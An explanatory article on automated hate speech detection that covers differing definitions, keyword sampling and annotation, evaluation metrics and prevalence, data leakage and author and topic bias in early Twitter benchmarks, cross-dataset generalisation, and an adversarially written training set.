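# Automated hate speech detection: classifier performance, annotation bias and the limits of benchmark comparisons

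## What hate speech classifiers do and how they are scored

A hate speech classifier is a program that predicts whether a piece of text, usually a social media post, attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Most classifiers give each text a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the program. Social media companies use them to find posts for removal or human review. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, name two other groups with an interest in them: police forces in countries where extreme hate speech is a crime, and non-profit centres that take reports from victims.

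Papers that present a new classifier usually report its performance as a single number, such as an F1 score of 0.90. Readers can interpret that number only if they know what the researchers counted as hate speech, where the posts came from, who labelled them, and what the metric leaves out.

### Definitions of hate speech

Laws, platforms and researchers define hate speech differently. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008), still in force, requires member states to punish people who publicly incite violence or hatred against a group because of its race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The list omits sex, sexual orientation and disability, although some states, such as Germany, protect more groups in their own law. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans "direct attacks against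 people" even if they don't incite violence or hatred. Its list of grounds is longer and includes caste, disability, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and serious disease. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) gave the people labelling their tweets a definition with no fixed list of grounds. It covers language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members.

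*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 240,000 tweets sampled at random from a single day, gives "I hate women" as an example of a hateful tweet. The sentence also fits the guideline of Davidson and colleagues, but it falls outside the EU decision because sex is not one of the grounds. An older version of Meta's policy explicitly banned saying "I hate" about protected groups. Meta has since deleted that line, so a moderator would now have to judge whether the sentence amounts to contempt. *HateDay* also gives "Greens are vermin" as a hateful example because its guidelines count political groups as targets, whereas Meta's list of protected characteristics does not include political views.

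In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions from laws, dictionaries, Wikipedia, research papers and platform rules, and broke each into its components. The count somewhat overstates the variety, since 278 are platform policies, and each platform publishes the same text in many languages. Their more useful finding may be that researchers borrow definitions freely. In one example they describe, the creators of a dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets took their definition from an American reference work. That definition covers gender and sexual orientation, while the legal definitions that Korre and colleagues found for Syria, Jordan and Israel cover neither.

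Some definitions also depend on information that a classifier lacks, because it receives only the text. The EU decision applies only to intentional conduct, and the guideline of Davidson and colleagues depends partly on the writer's intention. For this reason, Bäumler and colleagues argue that definitions for machine learning should refer to a text's content and form, and leave out the writer's intention and the effect on the victim. They also point out that the label "hate speech" means different things in datasets with different definitions, which undermines any comparison between classifiers trained on them.

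Hate speech is often confused with offensive language and toxicity. Offensive language means insults, profanity or aggression that do not target a protected group, such as swearing at a referee or at nobody in particular. Some datasets use the term more broadly. The guidelines in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019) count any post containing profanity or a targeted insult against an individual or group as offensive, so the category includes hate speech. Toxicity is broader still. It is the main measure of Perspective API, a free comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *How it Works* page defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one, "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service has a separate score for "identity attack", which is closer to hate speech.

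### From posts to a trained classifier

Nearly every classifier is built through the same sequence of steps, and the well-known *HateXplain* dataset illustrates them. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 English posts for it from Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation.

Hate speech is rare. In *HateDay*, on average 0.7% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, a random sample of 20,000 tweets would contain about 140 hateful ones, too few to train on. Mathew and colleagues therefore merged three existing lists of words associated with hate and offence, and kept only posts containing a listed word. This is called keyword sampling, and it is the most common method in the field. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and found that 73 used keyword sampling. The method delivers plenty of hateful posts, but it misses those that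 use none of the listed words, and the share of hateful posts in the dataset does not reflect the share on the platform. In the datasets listed in *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021), the hateful share runs from 6% to 43%.

Mathew and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to annotate, or label, the posts. They tried out 621 people, kept 253, and had three of them label each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The label that at least two of the three chose became the gold label, the one counted as correct. The three workers each chose a different label for 919 posts, which the researchers dropped from their analysis. That left 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts.

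Wang and colleagues found that 48 of their 135 datasets used a simple majority vote. They note that this procedure assumes that a correct answer exists and that it is the one most annotators agree on. Both assumptions are reasonable when annotators are applying a rulebook, but less so when researchers want to know what people find hateful. The 919 unresolved posts that were dropped are presumably among the hardest in the collection, so removing them makes the test easier than the actual task of classifying posts.

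How far annotators agree is a measurement in its own right, and the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two annotators each call 5% of posts hateful, choosing them blindly. They will still agree on about 90% of posts, because both say "not hateful" nearly all the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract this. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

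so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators. Alpha for HateXplain is 0.46, which Mathew and colleagues describe as much higher than for other hate speech datasets. The annotators of *HateDay*, working from a detailed rulebook, had to reach 0.7 in practice rounds before they could begin. Low agreement can come from careless work or from real differences of opinion, and the coefficient does not separate the two.

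Mathew and colleagues then split the posts, using 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, with the same mix of labels in each part. The program adjusts itself to the training posts, and the researchers use the development posts to choose settings, such as how large each adjustment should be. The published score comes from the test posts, of which there are just over 1,900. The researchers must keep these posts out of the earlier steps, because a model can score well from memory on posts it has already processed. This fault is called data leakage.

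Researchers have used four broad generations of model to classify hate speech. The oldest, word-count models, count how often each word or short phrase occurs in a post, give more weight to rarer terms, and learn which terms go with which label. Davidson and colleagues used one of these, a logistic regression. Neural networks came next. They represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words, and most take account of word order. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, began the third generation by splitting training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words in a very large body of ordinary text, which requires no human labels. In fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer and continue training on a few thousand labelled posts. Most of what the model has learned about English therefore comes from outside the hate speech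 dataset. The fourth generation consists of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These can classify a post zero-shot, meaning from a written instruction with no labelled examples.

Older methods are still in use. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Of these, 55.4% used large language models or transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

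### Precision, recall and the scores built on them

Every post in a test set falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are hateful posts that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are hateful posts that it misses. False positives (FP) are non-hateful posts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are non-hateful posts that it does not flag.

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier labels correctly. It is nearly useless when hateful posts are rare. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, a program that never flags anything is 99.3% accurate.

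Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags:

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision or recall can be made perfect on its own. Missed hate speech doesn't affect precision, so a classifier that flags only one blatantly hateful post has perfect precision. A classifier that flags every post has perfect recall, however many false alarms it raises. Raising the threshold for flagging a post usually improves precision but lowers recall.

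F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A single F1 value does not show whether precision or recall is weaker. A classifier with precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72 and misses 40% of hate speech. If the two values are swapped, F1 stays the same, but 40% of the posts the classifier flags are not hate speech. F1 also treats these two kinds of error as equally bad, which few moderators would, and it describes performance at only one classification threshold.

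With several classes, each class has its own F1, and macro F1 is their plain average:

Macro F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class K) / K

Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, whereas the most common class dominates an average weighted by class size. The best model of Davidson and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on the hate class its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of 0.51. The overall score was high because most of the tweets were offensive but not hateful, and the model was good at classifying those. Macro F1 would have exposed part of the problem, but a strong result on normal posts can still offset a weak one on hateful posts, so readers need the scores for each class.

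Average precision does away with the threshold. Rank all posts from the highest score to the lowest and move down the list, noting precision and recall at each step. Plotted against each other, these values form the precision-recall curve, and average precision is the area under it:

Average precision = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall over the top n posts. Suppose a list of ten posts contains two hateful ones, which the classifier ranks first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, and recall rises by 0.5 at each, so average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Tonneau and colleagues point out that very different patterns of precision and recall can produce the same area under the curve. Average precision also doesn't show whether the classifier would be usable at any threshold. Its baseline depends on the share of hateful posts. A random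 ordering scores about 0.5 when half of the posts are hateful and about 0.007 when 0.7% are.

A related measure, AUROC, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a randomly chosen non-hateful one. It does not depend on how common hateful posts are, so it is convenient for comparing datasets but does not reflect the problem in the next example.

### One classifier, two collections of posts

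A hypothetical classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 catches four out of five hateful posts and wrongly flags one in twenty of the rest. It could be run on two collections of posts. The first, like a balanced benchmark, has 1,000 hateful posts and 1,000 others. The second has 100,000 posts, of which 0.7% are hateful, the average share in *HateDay*, giving 700 hateful posts and 99,300 others.

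| | 2,000 posts, half of them hateful | 100,000 posts, 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged (TP) | 800 | 560 |
| Hateful posts missed (FN) | 200 | 140 |
| Other posts flagged (FP) | 50 | 4,965 |
| Other posts left alone (TN) | 950 | 94,335 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 800 / 850 = 0.94 | 560 / 5,525 = 0.10 |
| F1, hateful class | 1,600 / 1,850 = 0.86 | 1,120 / 6,225 = 0.18 |
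| Macro F1 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. On the balanced collection, 94% of its flags are right. On the realistic one about 10% are, and a moderator would have to read ten flagged posts to find one that is hateful. Accuracy meanwhile goes up. The cause is simply that one in twenty of a very large number of harmless posts is far more than four in five of a small number of hateful ones. If p is the prevalence, the hateful share of the collection, then

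Precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

To get back to a precision of 0.94 at a prevalence of 0.7% with the same recall, the classifier would have to cut its false positives among the 99,300 harmless posts from 4,965 to 35.

The example holds recall and the false positive rate fixed, but both can change on real data. The harmless posts in a keyword-sampled benchmark all contain a suspicious word, so they are probably harder to classify correctly than the harmless posts on a platform, most of which are about everyday topics. That would make the real fall in precision smaller than in the example. However, hateful posts that avoid the listed words may be harder to catch, which would lower recall. Measuring the combined effect requires a random sample of posts, such as *HateDay*. The arithmetic does show that the same program can have an F1 of 0.86 or 0.18 depending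 on prevalence, so neither score means much unless the prevalence is reported with it.

### Model, data or labels

When one classifier outscores another, the difference can come from the model, from the data or from the labels.

The model's effect on the score is the easiest to isolate, provided that researchers keep everything else the same. Mathew and colleagues trained several models on the same HateXplain split. Three neural networks from the generation before BERT reached macro F1 scores between 0.575 and 0.614, and fine-tuned BERT reached 0.674. The posts, labels and test set were identical, so the improvement came from BERT, including the text on which Google pretrained it. When the researchers also trained BERT on the words that annotators had highlighted as reasons for their labels, macro F1 rose to 0.687 and accuracy rose from 0.690 to 0.698. But with just over 1,900 test posts,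 the sampling error on each accuracy figure is about one percentage point, so an accuracy gain that small could be luck.

Changes to the data can shift a score about as much as a change of model. Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025), in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, merged three older datasets into one of 48,049 posts and ran many models on it. A support vector machine, a word-count method from the 1990s, had an accuracy of 88.5%, and RoBERTa, a more heavily pretrained version of BERT, had 91.5%. When the researchers removed links, user names, special characters and common words from the posts, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 89.4%, a drop about two thirds the size of the original gap between the two models. A reader who saw the two RoBERTa scores in separate papers could easily mistake the difference for an improvement in the model. Scores often fall much further when a classifier is trained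 on one dataset and tested on another.

Labels are the hardest of the three to check, because the test treats them as correct. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers experienced in hate speech detection reviewed the HateXplain test posts on which a newer model had disagreed with the gold label. The model disagreed on 597 of 1,922 posts, and the reviewers judged the label questionable in 335 of those. If the model was right in all 335 cases, its accuracy would rise from 69% to 86%. That is an upper limit, since a questionable label does not prove the model correct. The reviewers also looked only at disagreements, so they did not examine posts on which the model and the crowd annotators made the same mistake. Even so, a benchmark with this many questionable labels cannot show which of two models is better when their scores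 are only a point or two apart.

Researchers can also change the labels on purpose. In Davidson and colleagues' dataset of 24,783 tweets, 5.8% are labeled hate speech and 77.4% offensive. Abusaqer and colleagues, following earlier papers, merged the two categories into one called hateful, which covered 83.2% of the tweets. A program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 0.11 for hate speech under the original labels and 0.91 for hateful tweets under the merged ones.

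## The early Twitter benchmarks and the scores that did not survive re-testing

Two collections of tweets, published in 2016 and 2017, were for years the usual tests for English hate speech classifiers. By 2018, two research teams had reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on the older one, which made the problem look nearly solved. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) re-ran both models and found that each team had let test tweets into the training data. Correcting this lowered the scores by 0.20 and 0.15. Further tests suggested that much of the remaining performance came from quirks of the dataset.

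### Finding and labelling the tweets

The older dataset comes from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016). Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms about minorities, then chose 17 search terms from the results. A few were slurs, but most were topics or hashtags that drew hostile comments, such as "islam terrorism" and "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show My Kitchen Rules. Viewers often posted sexist remarks about the show's female contestants. The searches also turned up a few very prolific users. Over two months, Waseem and Hovy collected 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them: 1,972 as racist, 3,383 as sexist and 11,559 as neither.

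Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves, using a list of eleven criteria. These included using a slur and criticising a minority "without a well founded argument", a criterion much broader than most legal definitions of hate speech. A gender studies student then reviewed the labels, and agreement reached a kappa of 0.84. That is high for this field, but reviewing existing labels probably pushes agreement up. Most of the disagreements concerned sexism. For example, Waseem and Hovy had labelled a complaint about horrible lemon tarts on a cooking show as sexist, and the student had not.

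Davidson and colleagues started from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. The list was imprecise and included "charlie" and "bird". They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used a listed term, downloaded those users' timelines, and randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term. At least three workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The workers unanimously labelled only 1.3% of the tweets as hate speech.

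The labels also contain mistakes. The workers labelled one tweet as hate speech, apparently because they thought "curiosity" was a person the writer was insulting. They also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist words as only offensive. Other researchers later found a bias against African American English in the same labels.

### How test tweets got into the training

Arango and colleagues re-examined two neural networks that classified Waseem and Hovy's tweets as racist, sexist or neither. Researchers usually score such models by cross-validation. They split the dataset into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

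Pinkesh Badjatiya and colleagues built their 2017 model in two phases. They first trained a neural network on the labelled tweets to produce a list of numbers for each word. They then averaged these numbers over the words of each tweet and gave the averages to a separate classifier made of decision trees. They cross-validated only the second phase, so the network had already learned from every tweet and its label, including those later used for testing. If a word occurs in just two tweets, both racist, the network will adjust the word's numbers to indicate racism. If those two tweets then land in the test set, the decision trees can more or less get their labels from the word's numbers.

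Arango and colleagues reproduced the original result, a macro F1 of 0.931. When they ran the first phase on the training tweets alone and changed nothing else, the score fell to 0.731. Performance dropped most on the sexist class, where recall fell from 0.875 to 0.478. In 2016 Waseem and Hovy had reported an F1 of 0.739 for a plain logistic regression that counted short sequences of letters. The two studies may have used different kinds of average, and some tweets had disappeared in between, but the neural network's apparent lead of almost 20 points seems to come from the leak. A year before the re-test, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) had already reported in *All You Need is "Love"* that they could not reproduce the improvement from adding decision trees using the published code.

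The second model, by Sweta Agrawal and Amit Awekar, had a different fault. Hateful tweets were the minority, so the researchers oversampled them, putting three copies of each into the dataset to give them more weight in training. This common technique is harmless if applied only to the training set. But Agrawal and Awekar copied the tweets before splitting the dataset, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets.

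Arango and colleagues worked out how often this happens. If a share p of the tweets goes into the test set, the probability that a tripled tweet has copies on both sides is

3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p(1 − p)

which is 0.38 for p = 0.15. They concluded that a trivial program, one that flags a test tweet only when it finds the same tweet in the training set, would catch 38% of the hateful test tweets. But this greatly understates the problem. Most of the other 62% of hateful tweets have all three copies in the training set, so they never come up in the test. For a hateful tweet that is in the test set, the probability that both other copies are there too is only p², or about 0.02. The trivial program would therefore catch about 98% of hateful test tweets, with no false alarms and an F1 of about 0.99.

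When Arango and colleagues split the data before duplicating examples, the model's macro F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.796. They kept both models' original settings, so a little tuning might recover some of the loss.

| Macro F1 | Badjatiya and colleagues' model | Agrawal and Awekar's model |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Leak removed | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| No author in both training and test sets | 0.439 | 0.349 |
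| Trained on all of Waseem and Hovy's tweets, tested on another dataset | 0.475 | 0.472 |

The first two rows are for three classes and the last two for hateful against not hateful.

Readers can't always tell from a paper whether a score is free of leakage. Davidson and colleagues held out a tenth of their tweets for evaluation, but they then trained the final model on the entire dataset and used it to label the same tweets. They do not state which procedure produced their published scores. If the scores came from the final model, even the low ones for the hate class overstate its performance.

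### Recognising the author instead of the hate

The third row of the table concerns author bias, which arises when a few people write most of the tweets in a class. Waseem and Hovy disclosed that nine users had written all the racist tweets. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, traced 99% of the racist tweets to one account and more than 70% of the sexist ones to two others.

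A classifier that receives only the text can still exploit this. People tend to repeat subjects, phrases and hashtags across their tweets, and in this dataset recognising them is often enough to get the label right. Arango and colleagues imagined a program that can identify only the most prolific racist account and the most prolific sexist one, and labels everything else harmless. They put its macro F1 at 0.87, although the rounded shares in their paper give about 0.84. Either figure is higher than the scores of both corrected models, even though the program would miss every hateful tweet by anyone else.

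To test real models, they split the dataset so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. Recall on hateful tweets fell to 15% for one model and 4% for the other. The test was harsh because a handful of accounts had written most of the hateful tweets in the training set, and the models had little else to learn from. The low recall is therefore better evidence about the dataset than about neural networks.

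Arango and colleagues' fix is less convincing than their diagnosis. They limited each user to 250 tweets per class, added the 1,430 hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, and retrained both models on the resulting 7,006 tweets. They then tested the models on 9,000 tweets about women and immigrants from the SemEval 2019 research competition. F1 on the hateful class rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for one model and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other. Arango and colleagues attribute the rise to the more even spread of tweets across users, but the models had mostly just started to flag far more tweets, perhaps because hateful tweets now made up a larger share of the training set. The retrained models had a precision of only 0.45 and 0.48. Because 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would have a precision of 0.42 and an F1 of 0.59.

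### Recognising the topic instead of the hate

Keyword sampling can cause a similar problem, called topic bias. If most of the collected tweets on a topic are hateful, the topic itself predicts the label. Wiegand and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with abuse in two Twitter datasets. In Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues' dataset, which is close to a random sample, nearly all of the top ten were swear words or insults. In Waseem and Hovy's, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of the sexist tweets complained about women commentating on football. None of the 17 search terms is about sport, so the topic probably entered the dataset through the prolific accounts. If so, author bias and topic bias partly overlap here.

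Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them. When the researchers read the tweets, they judged at most 5% to be abusive.

They also measured how much the classifier's performance depended on such words. Its macro F1 on the original dataset was 0.805 with all words available, 0.747 without 25 topic words that had no evident link to abuse, and 0.763 without the 17 search terms. These losses are a minimum estimate of that dependence, because the researchers chose the 25 words by hand from the 100 most predictive and left in any such words further down the list.

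Wiegand and colleagues concluded more broadly from six datasets that sampling by topic produces more implicit abuse, such as stereotypes and sarcasm, and usually lower scores. But the datasets came from different platforms, which could explain some of the difference. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) compared near-random and topic sampling within the same source. F1 for abusive posts was 0.66 with near-random sampling and 0.52 with topic sampling on Wikipedia discussion pages, and 0.34 and 0.29 on comments from news sites. Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect, but the choice of source had a larger effect.

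### Testing on other datasets

Wiegand and colleagues recommend training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another, because a quirk such as the football tweets is unlikely to occur in both. Karan and Šnajder had done this with simple models and nine datasets in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online* (2018), and found that the models did not generalise.

Gröndahl and colleagues trained four kinds of model on each of four datasets and first tested each model on held-out posts from the same dataset. The kind of model made little difference. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, with racism and sexism merged, macro F1 ranged from 0.78 to 0.83, and a logistic regression reached 0.82. They then tested the trained models on the other datasets. A neural network that scored 0.83 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 0.44 on a small collection about refugees and Muslims, 0.28 on Davidson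 and colleagues' tweets, and 0.14 on Wikipedia comments. Flagging every Wikipedia comment would give about 0.10, so the network must have flagged the great majority of them.

Those models all predate BERT, whose pretraining on ordinary text might have helped. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT on four Twitter datasets. The fourth was OLID, whose guidelines count any profanity as offensive. They reduced all labels to abusive or not abusive, so hate speech and offensive language count as the same thing in these macro F1 scores:

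| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson and colleagues | Tested on Founta and colleagues | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a survey of such studies, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) summarise these results as drops of 2 to 30 points. The rows, which compare each model's score on its own dataset with its scores on the others, show drops of up to 35 points, not 30. They also show the OLID model scoring 14 points higher on Founta and colleagues' test tweets, but this only means that those tweets are easy to classify. The columns give a fairer comparison because they hold the test set fixed. In each column, every model trained on a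 different dataset scores lower than the one trained on the same dataset, by between 2 and 41 points.

BERT transferred well between some pairs of datasets. Founta and colleagues' dataset contains about 6,600 tweets that match OLID's search terms, which may explain why models trained on either did well on the other. Swamy and colleagues also argue that a larger share of abusive tweets in the training set helps, while Wiegand and colleagues attribute better transfer to explicit abuse and less biased sampling. Yin and Zubiaga find no consistent pattern. Because the datasets also differ in size, separating these explanations would require training sets matched in size.

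In the most recent and widest of these comparisons, *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, Jaf and Barakat (2024) fine-tuned BERT on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. They discarded posts until each dataset was half hateful, so random guessing would have a weighted F1 (an average weighted by class size) of about 0.50. BERT scored 0.930 when trained and tested on Davidson and colleagues' dataset, but averaged 0.583 on the other nine. The figures for Waseem and Hovy's dataset were 0.879 and 0.532. Training on the best of the ten, a collection from Gab, gave an average of only 0.656 on the other nine. None of these scores are comparable with those in the original papers. The 0.930, for instance, comes from 2,860 tweets, half of them hateful, and hate speech is much rarer in the full dataset.

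### Poor learning or different definitions

A classifier that learned well can still score low on a second dataset, because the two datasets may define hate speech differently. Many tweets that Waseem and Hovy would call sexist are merely offensive by Davidson and colleagues' labels, so a classifier that applied Waseem and Hovy's definition perfectly would lose points on the second dataset. Gröndahl and colleagues found signs of this when a network trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets wrongly flagged 64% of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues' workers had labelled offensive but not hateful. Yin and Zubiaga also cite an analysis by Paula Fortuna and colleagues, who compared the vocabulary of the classes and found that "hate speech" in Davidson and colleagues' dataset is very different from both racism and sexism in Waseem and Hovy's.

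Merging the labels removes some of this mismatch, but large drops remained when Swamy and colleagues merged them. Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, tried to measure the two effects separately. Their classifier learns without labelled posts. It starts from the name of a category, such as "muslim", collects related keywords from a set of posts, and uses them to label posts for its own training. The researchers treated the keywords as the definition, so they could change the definition and the posts one at a time.

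They started with keywords and posts from Waseem and Hovy's dataset and tested on a larger collection from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Accuracy was 69.8%. It rose to 75.1% with keywords from the larger collection, and to 81.4% with posts from there as well, so the definition, which the keywords stood in for, accounted for a little under half of the gap. Macro F1 was 0.583 at first, 0.578 with the new keywords and 0.766 with the new posts as well, so on that measure the definition accounted for none of the gap. One reason is that Waseem and Hovy's tweets hardly mention Asian people, so the classifier never learned to recognise posts about them, whichever keywords it had. This is only indirect evidence about hate speech detection, because the task was to sort posts already known to be hateful by the group they attack, and a list of keywords is a poor substitute for an annotator's rulebook.

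The tests by Arango and colleagues and by Wiegand and colleagues are better evidence that definitions can't fully explain the poor results. Arango and colleagues kept each user's tweets from appearing in both the training and test sets, and scores fell sharply even though both sets still came from the same dataset, with the same labellers and the same eleven criteria. In the test by Wiegand and colleagues, the classifier flagged 70% of tweets about football, which no definition of sexism would justify.

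Researchers can also test a classifier against the definition it was meant to learn, without using a second dataset. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) propose a procedure for this in *DefVerify* and find gaps between definitions and classifiers' behaviour on six popular benchmarks.

### Use of the datasets since the criticism

Researchers kept using both datasets after the criticism. Jaf and Barakat used both in 2024, and Abusaqer and colleagues used the newer one in 2025. Jaf and Barakat made sure that their training and test sets shared no content, and they also tested on other datasets, but they do not describe separating the sets by author.

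That precaution is hard to take. The public version of Davidson and colleagues' dataset contains no user names, so Arango and colleagues had to ask for them privately. The SemEval organisers refused a similar request, citing European privacy law and arguing that hate speech detection should be about language rather than users.

Waseem and Hovy's dataset has also been shrinking. They published only the tweets' identification numbers, so later researchers had to download the texts from Twitter, where many were no longer available. Arango and colleagues recovered 14,949 tweets in late 2018. Swamy and colleagues recovered 11,112, including only 17 of the 1,972 racist ones, presumably because the account that had posted nearly all of them no longer existed. Papers that report scores on "the Waseem and Hovy dataset" may therefore have used different collections, some of which contained almost no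 racist tweets. Tonneau and colleagues, who sampled their tweets at random, cite the 2019 re-examinations as grounds for doubting published scores.

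## Training-set size and composition: a dataset written to fool classifiers

A new classifier often comes with a new and larger training set, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. In a hypothetical example, model A, trained on 10,000 texts, has an F1 of 0.74. Model B is newer, was trained on 40,000 texts, and has an F1 of 0.80 on the same test set. Retraining A on B's 40,000 texts raises its F1 to 0.79, so the data accounts for 0.05 of the 0.06 improvement and the model for the remaining 0.01.

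Those five points could still have two causes, because B's training set is four times as large and its examples may also be more useful. A third run, with A trained on 10,000 texts drawn at random from B's set, would separate the two. If A then scored 0.77, three of the five points would come from the choice of texts and the other two from the size of the set.

*PersonaHate* (2026) trained three models on the same machine-generated texts and tested them on the same four benchmarks. BERT averaged an F1 of 0.734, RoBERTa 0.746 and the newer DeBERTa-v3 0.775. Separating the effects of a training set's size and composition is harder than comparing models on identical data, and much of the evidence comes from an unusual dataset of texts that people wrote to fool a classifier.

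### How scores rise with more examples

A learning curve plots a model's score against the number of training examples. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, measured such curves for Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian. They fine-tuned pretrained models on between 10 and 2,000 labelled posts, drew ten random samples of each size, and tested on other posts from the same dataset. A logarithm fitted the results well:

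Macro F1 = β₀ + β₁ ln N

N is the number of training posts, and each doubling of N adds the same amount, β₁ ln 2. For a Spanish model, β₁ was 0.079, so each doubling added about 5.5 points. For a multilingual model already trained on 20,000 English texts, doubling the Spanish data added only 2.5 points.

If anything, the formula overstates how much large datasets help. It implies that going from 20 to 200 posts helps as much as going from 200 to 2,000, but the Spanish model gained 22 points from the first step and 12 from the second, and the Italian model gained 33 and 6. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), also found that the first step often helped more. On the early Twitter benchmarks, *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) reports that BERT's F1 was mostly stable once it had about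 30% of the training data.

These curves show the effect of adding more of the same kind of text. They suggest that going from 10,000 to 40,000 similar texts should bring a few points at most, so a much larger gain probably has some other cause.

### Four rounds of trying to fool the model

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, built a dataset by having trained annotators try to write texts that a classifier would get wrong. The researchers first merged eleven existing datasets into a training set of 468,928 texts, 22% of them hateful or toxic, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on it. The annotators then typed their texts into a web page, which immediately showed them how the model had classified each one. At the end of the round, the researchers retrained the model with the new texts included, and the annotators started again on the improved version.

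In the first round, annotators relied on their own ideas. In the second, the researchers gave them a list of known weaknesses to exploit. In the third and fourth, annotators looked for real hateful content online and wrote altered versions of it. Each annotator also focused on one targeted group in the fourth round.

From the second round on, half of the texts were perturbations, each a copy of another text with the smallest change that reverses its label. An annotator might replace "black people" with "the local council", or turn an attack into "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". A model can't label both versions correctly from their shared words alone. This directly counters the topic bias in the early Twitter datasets.

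| Round | Texts | Share hateful | Share that fooled the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 65% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 50% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 50% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 50% | 27.7% |
| All | 41,255 | 54% | 36.6% |

In round 1 the model misclassified 64.6% of non-hateful texts and 49.2% of hateful ones. Across the later rounds, the models misclassified only 18% of threats but 46% of texts with implied hostility. The falling totals probably understate the models' progress, since the annotators were also getting better at fooling them.

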